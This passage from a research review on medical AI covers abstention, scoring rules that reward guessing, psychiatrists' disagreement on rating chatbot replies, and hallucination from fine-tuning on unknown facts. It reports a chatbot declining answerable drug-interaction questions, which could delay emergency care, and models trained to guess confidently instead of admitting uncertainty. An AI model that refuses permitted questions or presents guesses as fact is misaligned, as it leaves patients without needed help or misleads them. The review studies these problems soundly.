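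Adding the option to abstain usually increased uncertainty much more than removing the crucial details did. In a medical assistant, the missing details should have the larger effect, because it ought to become less certain when a vital fact is missing, whether or not it can abstain. Larger models were not consistently better, and adding worked examples to the prompt hardly changed how often models abstained. Machcha and colleagues chose those examples for their similarity to the test question, not to show when to abstain, so the result is only weak evidence against examples written for that purpose.

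The finding suggests that telling the model it may abstain would be an easy improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped, without causing many more needless abstentions. A smaller, non-medical test of 50 questions in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) was less encouraging. An instruction to abstain eliminated false answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

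### Why grading can undo the lesson

Even good example answers that express uncertainty may have little lasting effect if later training rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 30% sure should guess, because guessing earns 0.3 points on average. They found that nine of ten popular tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". A request for clarification would also earn nothing under this scoring, so a model that asked for the child's weight would get the same score as one that invented a wrong dose.

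Their remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A target of 75% means a penalty of three points (the paper prints two, evidently a slip), and a target of 90% means nine. At the 75% target, the student who is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing.

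Kalai and colleagues propose this as a change to tests, but the same incentive applies when a developer uses right-or-wrong scores in reinforcement learning. The last stage of Tülu 3's training used such scores to reward answers that a program could check, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that this stage reduced abstention. They suspect that the clear-cut reward caused this.

### Withholding the least certain answers

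A developer can also leave the model as it is and decide afterwards which answers to show. Singhal and colleagues tried this with Flan-PaLM, the model from which they made Med-PaLM, on the US exam questions in MedQA. They had it answer each question 41 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and took the most common answer. They used the share of the 41 that agreed with it as a measure of confidence, and withheld the answers with the least agreement, as if deferring those questions to a person. When they withheld 45% of the answers, 82.5% of the rest were correct.

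When it answered every question, it had scored 67.6%, using 11 answers per question instead of 41. If the number of answers made little difference, the results per 100 questions would be as follows. The last two rows use the scoring rule above.

| For every 100 questions | Answer all | Withhold 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers shown | 67.6 | 45.4 |
| Wrong answers shown | 32.4 | 9.6 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 67.6 | 45.4 |
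| Score with a three-point penalty | −29.6 | 16.5 |

Withholding answers removes more than two thirds of the errors, but it looks like a serious loss of ability when measured by an ordinary exam score. Of the 45 withheld answers, about 22 would have been right and 23 wrong. Withholding is therefore worthwhile here if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right one does good, and if someone is available to take the withheld questions.

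Like SAGE's majority vote, this method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The experiment also didn't directly test unknown facts or missing details, since every exam question has a correct answer and supplies the information needed to find it. Singhal and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, but it shows that even an older model's answers gave a usable sign of when they were likely to be wrong.

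### When not answering is dangerous

Deferring means assuming that the patient can wait. A cautious design can also leave some questions unanswered. MIND, a psychiatry chatbot, was built to answer only from approved patient leaflets and similar sources. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026) tested it on 50 common questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. MIND said that no answer was available for 12 of them, while ChatGPT and OpenEvidence answered all 50. MIND generally could not answer questions about drug interactions.

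Hish and colleagues defend replying that no answer is available, arguing that such questions usually depend on the patient and should go to a clinician. That is reasonable for someone planning to start a new medicine next week. But someone who has just taken escitalopram with an MAOI, an older type of antidepressant, may need emergency care within hours, and such a reply could delay it.

We can't tell from the study how often declining was the safer choice, because Hish and colleagues left the 12 questions out of the scoring for all three systems. This is the same selection effect as in Med-PaLM's training data, but in the test. On the other 38 questions, they found no significant correlation between whether the psychiatrists thought a question needed a doctor and whether MIND or ChatGPT had advised seeing one. A correlation would have been hard to find, because the psychiatrists thought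 most of the questions needed a doctor and agreed only slightly in their ratings. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that models advise seeing a doctor where that advice is most needed.

In an emergency, the right advice can be clear even when the diagnosis is very uncertain. Suppose a sudden, severe headache has a 5% chance of being a bleed in the brain, and that missing a bleed is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Going to hospital is then the better choice whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 1%. A model set to answer only when its confidence in the diagnosis is at least 75% would give no advice, even though the patient should clearly go at once. A confidence target for urgent questions should therefore apply to the recommended action.

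Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, worked with physicians on principles that make this distinction. They sort questions by urgency as well as by type of uncertainty:

- If the patient can supply the missing details in conversation, the model should ask for them.
- If the answer requires an examination or test, it should explain this, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a safe way to find out more.
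- If it can't rule out an emergency, it should ask a few targeted questions and, in the same reply, explain what to do now and which symptoms mean that the person should get urgent help.
- If the danger is already clear, it should tell the person to act immediately.

These principles came from rubrics that physicians had corrected for 7,034 real medical questions. Training a small Qwen model on those examples raised its score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%. The rubrics also covered accuracy, completeness and clarity, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better handling of uncertainty.

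There is the least evidence on questions that depend on the patient's values. AbstentionBench includes subjective questions, on which even the best model it tested was unreliable, but it mainly checks whether a model avoids giving a definite answer. A model could pass by telling the man with prostate cancer that the choice is personal, without giving him the facts he needs to make it.

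## What happens when experts disagree about the ideal answer?

One psychiatrist can write a seemingly excellent reply to a person with suicidal thoughts, and another can judge it inadequate, without either having made a mistake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such differences arise. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to invented messages from people with mental health problems.

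The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. One man admits he is drinking more and that hangovers are affecting his work, while another never mentions alcohol but describes a more elaborate evening routine, bad mornings and looks from his wife. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together studying the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes followed.

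### How far the psychiatrists agreed

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variation. This single-rater version indicates how well one psychiatrist's score can substitute for another's. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent.

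Krippendorff's alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and random scoring gives about 0. The usual advice is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

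| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
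| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every value indicates poor reliability. The usual remedy is to average over more raters. The reliability of an average of $k$ raters is $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the ICC for a single rater. Reaching 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Even then, the developer would know only that another panel of the same size would produce a similar average, and that average might not match the standard of any psychiatrist on either panel.

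Disagreement also depended on the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the typical distance of an answer's three scores from their mean. This distance was largest for replies to people with hallucinations, at 0.602 points. It was 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.256 points.

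### A standard that neither psychiatrist holds

On the boundaries scale, a 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of them (96%) a 2. Averaging the two scores gives those 163 answers a 3, the score for an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, although neither psychiatrist judged them that way.

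The experts explained the gap in their interviews. A considered a reply adequate if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because nobody can tell from a message how isolated a user is or who else they might consult.

The scale exaggerated this dispute by combining two questions, whether the answer discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A reply that did only the second partly fits both a 2 and a 4. If the psychiatrists had answered two separate yes-or-no questions, they might have agreed about what each reply contained. The remaining disagreement would be about whether a disclaimer is necessary, which a developer could decide openly.

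The 96% is also less dramatic because C wasn't singling out the answers A liked. C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 answers, including 89% of those A had not scored 4. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low, but a constant gap in strictness has the same effect. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never disagreed about which answers were better.

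Jafari and colleagues found a different clinical outlook behind each psychiatrist's scores:

- A put safety first and asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little therapeutic help.
- B cared most about whether the person would seek help. A safe reply could fail by being so cold that the person closed the chat and did not try again.
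- C emphasised culture and stage of development, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and wanted the AI's limits made plain.

All three are defensible, but the account of C doesn't fit the published scales. Jafari and colleagues say that C considered the replies more harmful than the other two did, citing C's high scores for severity and likelihood of harm, but a 5 on their scales means no foreseeable harm. Unless C misread the scales, C considered the replies safer than the others did and still objected to the missing disclaimers.

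### How one outlook, or several, gets into a model

Five clinicians wrote Med-PaLM's 65 exemplars, an average of 13 each. If C had written a set like that, nearly every answer would have included a reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and the model would have learned to copy the reminder along with the medical advice. A small group of authors can also omit an outlook. If 30% of psychiatrists share a certain view of good care, the chance that no one in a randomly chosen group holds it is 34% with three authors and 17% with five. The resulting model may be consistent, but its users can't tell whose outlook it follows.

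A large dataset with many authors will probably include every common view. How the model uses these views depends on the type of data.

A model trained on example answers learns to imitate each expert view some of the time. If a third of the experts always include a reminder, the rest never do, and nothing in the question shows which expert is answering, the training loss is lowest when the model includes the reminder with a probability of one third. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers by chance.

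With numerical scores, the developer usually averages them, and the model learns to aim for the compromise. With preference data, the majority tends to win. A common method gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that the probability of an expert preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two thirds of experts prefer replies without a reminder, those replies get a reward about 0.69 higher. Reinforcement learning then favours them. Unless the developer limits how much training can change the model, the model may stop giving reminders altogether, and the other third of the experts would then have no influence on its final behaviour.

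These choices affect some patients more than others. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may reduce overreliance on AI but may also drive away people who have little other support. Looser boundaries may keep those people talking but could lead them to mistake the model for a therapist.

### Do other experts agree more?

Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues present their result only as proof that such disagreement can occur. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so we don't know how consistently each would rate the same answer. Psychiatrists also disagree about human patients. In field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, chance-corrected agreement on diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition.

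Low reliability can also mean that the answers were too similar. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, a 2026 study with four raters, alpha was negative for four models whose behaviour hardly changed, even though the raters agreed about them most. Many of the psychiatrists' scores were close to 4 or 5, which leaves little real variation for an ICC to detect, but this can't explain gaps of more than a point in their average scores for boundaries and empathy.

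Other researchers have found much higher agreement. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate 151 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Most questions allowed only "yes", "partly", "no" or "not applicable". For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether replies were desirable or undesirable. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had two counselling experts judge whether an AI counsellor's replies were harmful.

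| Ratings | Possible answers | Pairs of experts in exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues, all factors | 1 to 5 | 32–38% |
| Vowels and colleagues, all main items | mostly yes, partly or no | 89.4% |
| Vowels and colleagues, autonomy and boundaries | mostly yes, partly or no | 89.1% |
| Vowels and colleagues, severity of suicide risk | none, low, high or imminent | 65.7% |
| OpenAI, mental health replies | desirable or undesirable | 71–77% |
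| Lee and colleagues, harm | harmful or not | 72–81% |

Lee and colleagues do not report the last figure directly. They compare each expert with an AI judge, and the published accuracy figures imply that one expert considered 82 of 91 dialogues harmful and the other 67 of 90. The two experts must have disagreed on between 16 and 24 of the 86 dialogues they both judged.

Fewer options make exact agreement easier, since two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Agreement is also easy if nearly every answer deserves the same rating, as with the ratings of Med-PaLM 2. If 94% of the ratings for boundaries in K-Bench were "yes" and the rest "no", clinicians rating at random in those proportions would agree 88.7% of the time, almost as often as the actual clinicians did. Leading models scored close to the maximum on these items, and Vowels and colleagues do not correct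 their percentages for chance, so chance agreement may be a serious problem.

In MHSafeEval, the AI judge agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of dialogues and with the second on 80.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater gives each verdict, was only 0.327 and 0.387. The first expert judged nine dialogues harmless, and the AI judge agreed on only four of them.

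Training probably contributed to K-Bench's high agreement too. Each clinician rated five practice conversations, then received individual feedback with the expected rating and the reasons for it. This feedback was more specific than a group discussion and taught the clinicians to apply a particular standard. Their agreement is good evidence that clinicians can learn a shared standard, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen it themselves.

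Even after this training, the clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk much less often than on the severity of self-harm (83.9%). Most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent, but even that difference can decide whether a person needs follow-up or emergency help.

Agreement between raters depends on the wording of a question as well as the number of options. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four raters had an ICC of 0.82 on how far a model had come in recognising the problem, but only 0.51 on its interpretation. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on how far replies soothed the user and 0.40 on how far the replies endorsed the user's view. Developers can therefore get more consistent ratings by asking what a reply does, but they still have to decide what they want from a good reply.

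### Doctors who disagreed with the answer key

Experts can disagree even when a question has an official answer. In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues gave clinicians 319 US exam questions from MedQA and allowed them to look things up. One clinician answered all of them and matched the answer key 52.0% of the time. Nine others shared the same questions and individually matched the key between 50.7% and 58.8% of the time. Guessing among the five options would give 20%.

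These questions were far from typical, because Recchia and colleagues selected them so that GPT-4 had missed 80% according to the key, and excluded any whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search. Selecting questions that a model missed favors hard questions, but also questions with a faulty key, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of a test's questions, and a model is marked wrong on all of those and on 12% of the others. About a fifth of the questions it is marked wrong on will then have a faulty key.

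For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the official answer was wrong, or British and American practice differed. Most of the clinicians were based in the UK, so a difference in practice is a plausible explanation for some questions. Such differences would also affect a developer who hired doctors in one country to write answers for patients in another.

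The clinicians could also see GPT-4's answer, which may have influenced them. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues warned them that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and with the key 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. An expert who edits a model's draft may therefore be less independent than one who writes an answer from scratch.

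Lawyers disagreed too. Three attorneys reviewed every sentence of each model-written argument about contract law or evidence law. For 17% of the sentences on contracts and 23% of those on evidence, one attorney objected and the other two did not.

### Consensus panels and declared standards

A panel can reduce many opinions to one answer. Vowels and colleagues took the most common rating for each item, and two members of their team reviewed ties and other disagreements against the conversation and the rubric. This is a sensible way to correct oversights, such as when someone misses a sentence in which the patient mentioned having pills.

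Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have settled the dispute over disclaimers, since A or C would have had to give up a considered view of good care. They also warn that long discussion may lead experts to conform instead of judging independently. A panel can avoid this by recording individual ratings before the discussion, as K-Bench did. Another option is to drop the disputed items, as Recchia and colleagues did when they left the 97 questions out of their main results. Dropping them from training data, though, would remove the cases on which a model most needs guidance.

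An automated grader can look better than it is when it is compared with a panel's consensus. K-Bench's AI judge matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than individual clinicians. But if each clinician independently matched the consensus on 94.4% of yes-or-no items, any two of them would match each other on about 89.4%, so the judge may be no more consistent than a typical clinician. *What Users Cannot See* includes a similar warning about comparing an AI judge with an average of expert ratings.

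Alternatively, the developer can choose one standard and publish it. OpenAI has detailed written guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating replies or advising on the approach. In automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied with the guides 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version.

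A declared standard makes a model more predictable and gives critics something definite to challenge. But the 92% measures compliance with OpenAI's standard, which a clinician with C's outlook might reject. Consistent grading doesn't solve this either. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), AI judges were highly consistent when they repeated their ratings (reliability of 0.92 to 0.98). Yet when one of them, GPT-4o, disagreed with the clinicians, it was most often over replies that the clinicians rated as best practice and GPT-4o rated as having high potential for harm.

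### Keeping the experts' views apart

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their outlook before they start, then storing each rating with that expert's outlook. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose outlook suits people in immediate danger. Choosing the weights is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user may be in crisis or just curious, and nobody has yet shown how a model should switch between outlooks during a conversation.

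Separate labels can also reveal solutions that an average hides. A reply that briefly reminded the user it came from an AI and recommended seeing a professional would probably have satisfied A and C, and B too if it was warm enough. Where no reply can satisfy everyone, the developer can treat strong disagreement as a reason to make the model more cautious or to involve a person. Separate labels add cost because several experts must rate each answer.

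Training for several objectives at once separates the criteria instead of the experts. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, tried this with empathy and safety. In simplified form, their method aims for a combined reward

$$r = w\,r_{\text{empathy}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{safety}}$$

where $w$ is the weight given to empathy. If the more empathetic of two answers is also the safer one, training pushes the model towards it more strongly. If it is less safe, the push weakens or even reverses.

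The team compared seven models in pairs. The model trained only on empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. The model trained on empathy and safety won 77.6% and 62.6%, a considerable gain in safety with some loss of empathy. Adding more criteria reduced the safety gain. Models trained on safety and four or five other criteria won between 51.8% and 53.7% of their safety comparisons, not significantly more than the untrained model's 46.8%.

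The preferences used in training came from GPT-5, not clinicians. The team surveyed 335 people with recent experience of mental health problems, and GPT-5 played patients based on their survey responses, both to rank the training answers and to judge the comparisons. When clinicians compared one of the trained models with the untrained one, they preferred the trained model overall on every criterion, but agreed little about individual answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.184 on safety and 0.048 on which answer was better overall. The method lets a developer adjust the balance between empathy and safety, but someone still has to choose that balance and decide whose idea of safety the model should learn.

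## Can a correct expert answer teach a model to make things up?

An expert's correct answer can still be a harmful example if the expert relied on information the model doesn't have. Suppose a hospital trains a model to draft discharge notes on notes its doctors wrote. One doctor writes that a patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was 1.4 on the morning she went home. The doctor read the number on a laboratory screen, but the records given to the model stop the evening before. The model can't learn how to find the number from those records, but it can learn to state a creatinine value without qualification at that point in a discharge note.

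### Averaging over what the expert knew

Let $x$ be the model's input, $y$ the answer and $z$ the information that only the expert had. A model trained on $x$ and $y$ alone learns

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

which is the average of what experts would write for each possible $z$, weighted by how likely that $z$ is given the input. Writing an answer from this average is equivalent to picking a $z$ at random and then answering as an expert who had really seen it. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, pointed out this equivalence and considered it very bad for safety, because a model that lacks information should ask for it.

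Suppose the patient's creatinine could fall into any of five ranges, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given her records. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and samples from them picks the right range with probability

$$0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$$

The model's answers are wrong 74% of the time, but they all sound as confident as the doctor's. Always choosing the most likely range would raise its accuracy from 26% to only 40%.

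Training on a million flawless notes of the same kind, or hiring better doctors to write them, would still leave the model at 26%. Its average loss on the choice of range is lowest, at 1.47, when it learns exactly those five probabilities. Moving half of its probability to "the records do not give a value" would raise the loss by 0.69, because no doctor in the training set wrote that.

An invented value can also affect the rest of the note. After inventing a high creatinine, the model may advise stopping a drug that strains the kidneys. *Shaking the foundations*, a mathematical analysis from 2021, treats the expert's private information as hidden moves in a game and concludes that this kind of "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

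The gap between writer and model can be in skill instead of information. Gao's example is a person who rarely uses a calculator because they are better than the model at mental arithmetic. In medicine, a pharmacist might work out a child's dose mentally and write down only the result. A model trained on such answers would learn to state a dose without calculating it. If instead the model has more knowledge than the writer, it learns to withhold some of it, which Gao considers wasteful but generally less dangerous.

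### Doctors' edits to AI-drafted notes

Many clinics now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects before filing. Each correction could serve as a free expert example for the developer. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and the company Abridge examined 30,000 such notes from more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% contained at least one clinical edit that the model's input did not support.

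An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers then checked a random 20 of the flagged notes and found that 80% contained an unsupported edit, so the estimate is 80% of 57%, or 45.6%. Because the sample was so small, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. The estimate also leaves out any unsupported edits that the tagger missed. An unsupported edit may still be accurate, because the doctor may have noticed a rash that nobody mentioned aloud or spoken to the patient's daughter afterwards.

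Jeong and colleagues classify edits in three ways:

- A clinical edit changes the medical content, by correcting an error, adding something omitted, cutting something unnecessary, making a term more specific or changing the degree of certainty. A non-clinical edit changes only the format or style.
- A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it and ungrounded if it doesn't.
- A global edit would suit clinicians in general, while a personal one reflects an individual's taste, such as a preference for bullet points.

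Real edits of this kind are not public, so the training experiment used semi-synthetic ones. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary written by the patient's clinician, so the facts it added came from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

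For comparison, Jeong and colleagues also trained the three models directly on the clinicians' summaries. They used three measures of similarity to what clinicians write and three of groundedness, which is how well the patient's records support the summary. Across the three models, all nine similarity scores improved and all nine groundedness scores worsened. Training on the simulated edits gave the same general pattern.

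To prevent this, the team had GPT-5.5 identify the individual edits in each summary, label them and undo the ungrounded ones before training. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training data | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the records | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
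| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81.1% | 2.4 |
| All identified ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Filtering kept 93% of the gain in overlap and recovered 86% of the loss in supported claims. A developer who measured only overlap would have seen almost no difference between the filtered and unfiltered data, and would have missed that a quarter of the claims were unsupported after training on the unfiltered data.

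The percentages make the filtered model look slightly better than it was, because its summaries grew from an average of 109 words before training to 220 after. Training on all the edits raised the average to 280. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, each summary contained about 2.4 times as many unsupported claims after filtered training as before training, and about 6.3 times as many after unfiltered training.

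Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better grounded than that of the model trained on unfiltered data. With ungrounded edits removed from the training data, the trained model's summary was better in three cases, about equal in six and worse in one. With personal edits removed too, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. The labels for personal edits were poor, as the tagger agreed with experts on only 13 of 25.

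Some facts that looked ungrounded may have come from notes missing from MIMIC-III. GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and filtered them, which could have made filtering easier, though the main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. The experiment shows that training on unsupported additions can make summaries less faithful, but the size of the effect with real edits is unknown.

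In an earlier experiment, described in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed the unsupported facts by hand. Two senior medical students first marked every unsupported or wrong statement in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. A version of Llama 2 trained on the original summaries made 2.60 such statements per summary, and one trained on the cleaned versions made 1.55 without leaving out more key facts. Each model wrote only 20 test summaries, so chance may explain part of the difference. GPT-4, a stronger model, made 0.70 such statements per summary with five original examples in its prompt and 0.40 with five cleaned ones, which was only slightly better than the 0.45 it made with no examples.

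### Facts missing from the model's memory

A question about general medicine may need no patient records, but the expert can still know something that the model didn't learn in pretraining. The formula is the same, except that $z$ is now a fact in the expert's memory. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made this argument in a public lecture in April 2023, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

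Schulman used *Star Wars* as an example in the lecture, according to The Decoder. Training a model to say that *Star Wars* is science fiction teaches it to give answers it knows, if it already knows the genre. But if it has never encountered the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing. People who write example answers usually can't tell which of these they are teaching. Schulman expected the same problem with synthetic data, when a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

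Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea with short questions about people, places and works. They asked the base model PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varying prompts and some randomness, and grouped the facts by how often the model answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from each group, for 50 passes through the data, and tested the copies on other questions.

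| Facts used in training | Correct on all test questions | Correct on facts the base model knew well |
|---|---|---|
| Well known to the base model | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Fairly well known | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Barely known | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Training on unknown facts made the model fail on nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably, even though every training answer was correct. The damage came late in training, as the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, the model trained on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly. In mixed datasets, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the model learned more of the unknown facts. The harm also extended to new kinds of question, so training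 on the locations of obscure places could worsen answers about company founders.

Early stopping therefore offers some protection, but it is harder to apply when a dataset covers many tasks that each need a different amount of training. The risk may be particularly high with a very small set of example answers. Med-PaLM's training repeated its few examples many times, so any facts in them that the model didn't know could have contributed to the incorrect content it produced, though nobody tested this.

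In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model answers unfamiliar questions with a "blind guess", the mixture of answers that best fits all the unfamiliar examples in its training set. To test this, they trained Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the model increasingly split its guesses between B and C as the subject became less familiar. This is very close to the averaging in the formula, with the probabilities coming from the answers to unfamiliar training questions.

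Training can also give a model a harmless response to questions it can't answer. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model learned to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Using the same number of "I don't know" answers on random questions didn't work, because the model then said it about as often when it knew the answer as when it didn't. Adding a fixed proportion of doubtful answers is therefore not enough to teach a model appropriate doubt.

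### Does the model learn to guess, or lose what it knew?

Schulman's explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this against another explanation, that new facts overwrite similar old ones. They first reproduced the earlier result with newer models, whose accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned new ones.

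They then trained a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Both kinds taught the model to state facts it had not known, so under the behavioural explanation they should do similar harm. Training on a million invented places lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points when the names were realistic and by no more than four when they were codes. When the team made the names partly random, the damage shrank as the model's internal representations of the invented places became less similar to those of real places.

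This is strong evidence that interference between similar facts causes much of the forgetting. Schulman's explanation could still hold for questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only errors on facts it had known. Kang and colleagues did test such questions, and found that the model copied the kind of answer it had learned to give. Training on unfamiliar facts can plausibly do both kinds of harm.

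Interference may matter a lot in medicine, where similar drugs often have similar names. Sitagliptin, linagliptin and saxagliptin are all diabetes drugs, but people with poor kidney function need a lower dose of some but not others. Training a model on a new drug in this family might make it less accurate about the older ones. Nobody has tested this directly, and Kaplan and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion weights.

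The same study found two ways to limit the damage. One penalises the model during training for moving its predicted probabilities too far from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the loss on known facts from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The other trains only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model then learned the format of the answers and kept its old knowledge, but learned just 1% of the new facts. This would suit a developer who wants the example answers to teach only how to respond.

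*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, adding a small number of already known facts late in training.

### Three remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to give the model the information the expert had. If the input includes the laboratory report, $z$ becomes part of $x$ and the model can copy the creatinine value instead of guessing it. For general facts, retrieval can supply the relevant guideline. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) consider retrieval and further pretraining better than supervised fine-tuning for adding knowledge, which agrees with the results on Brazil's health guidelines.

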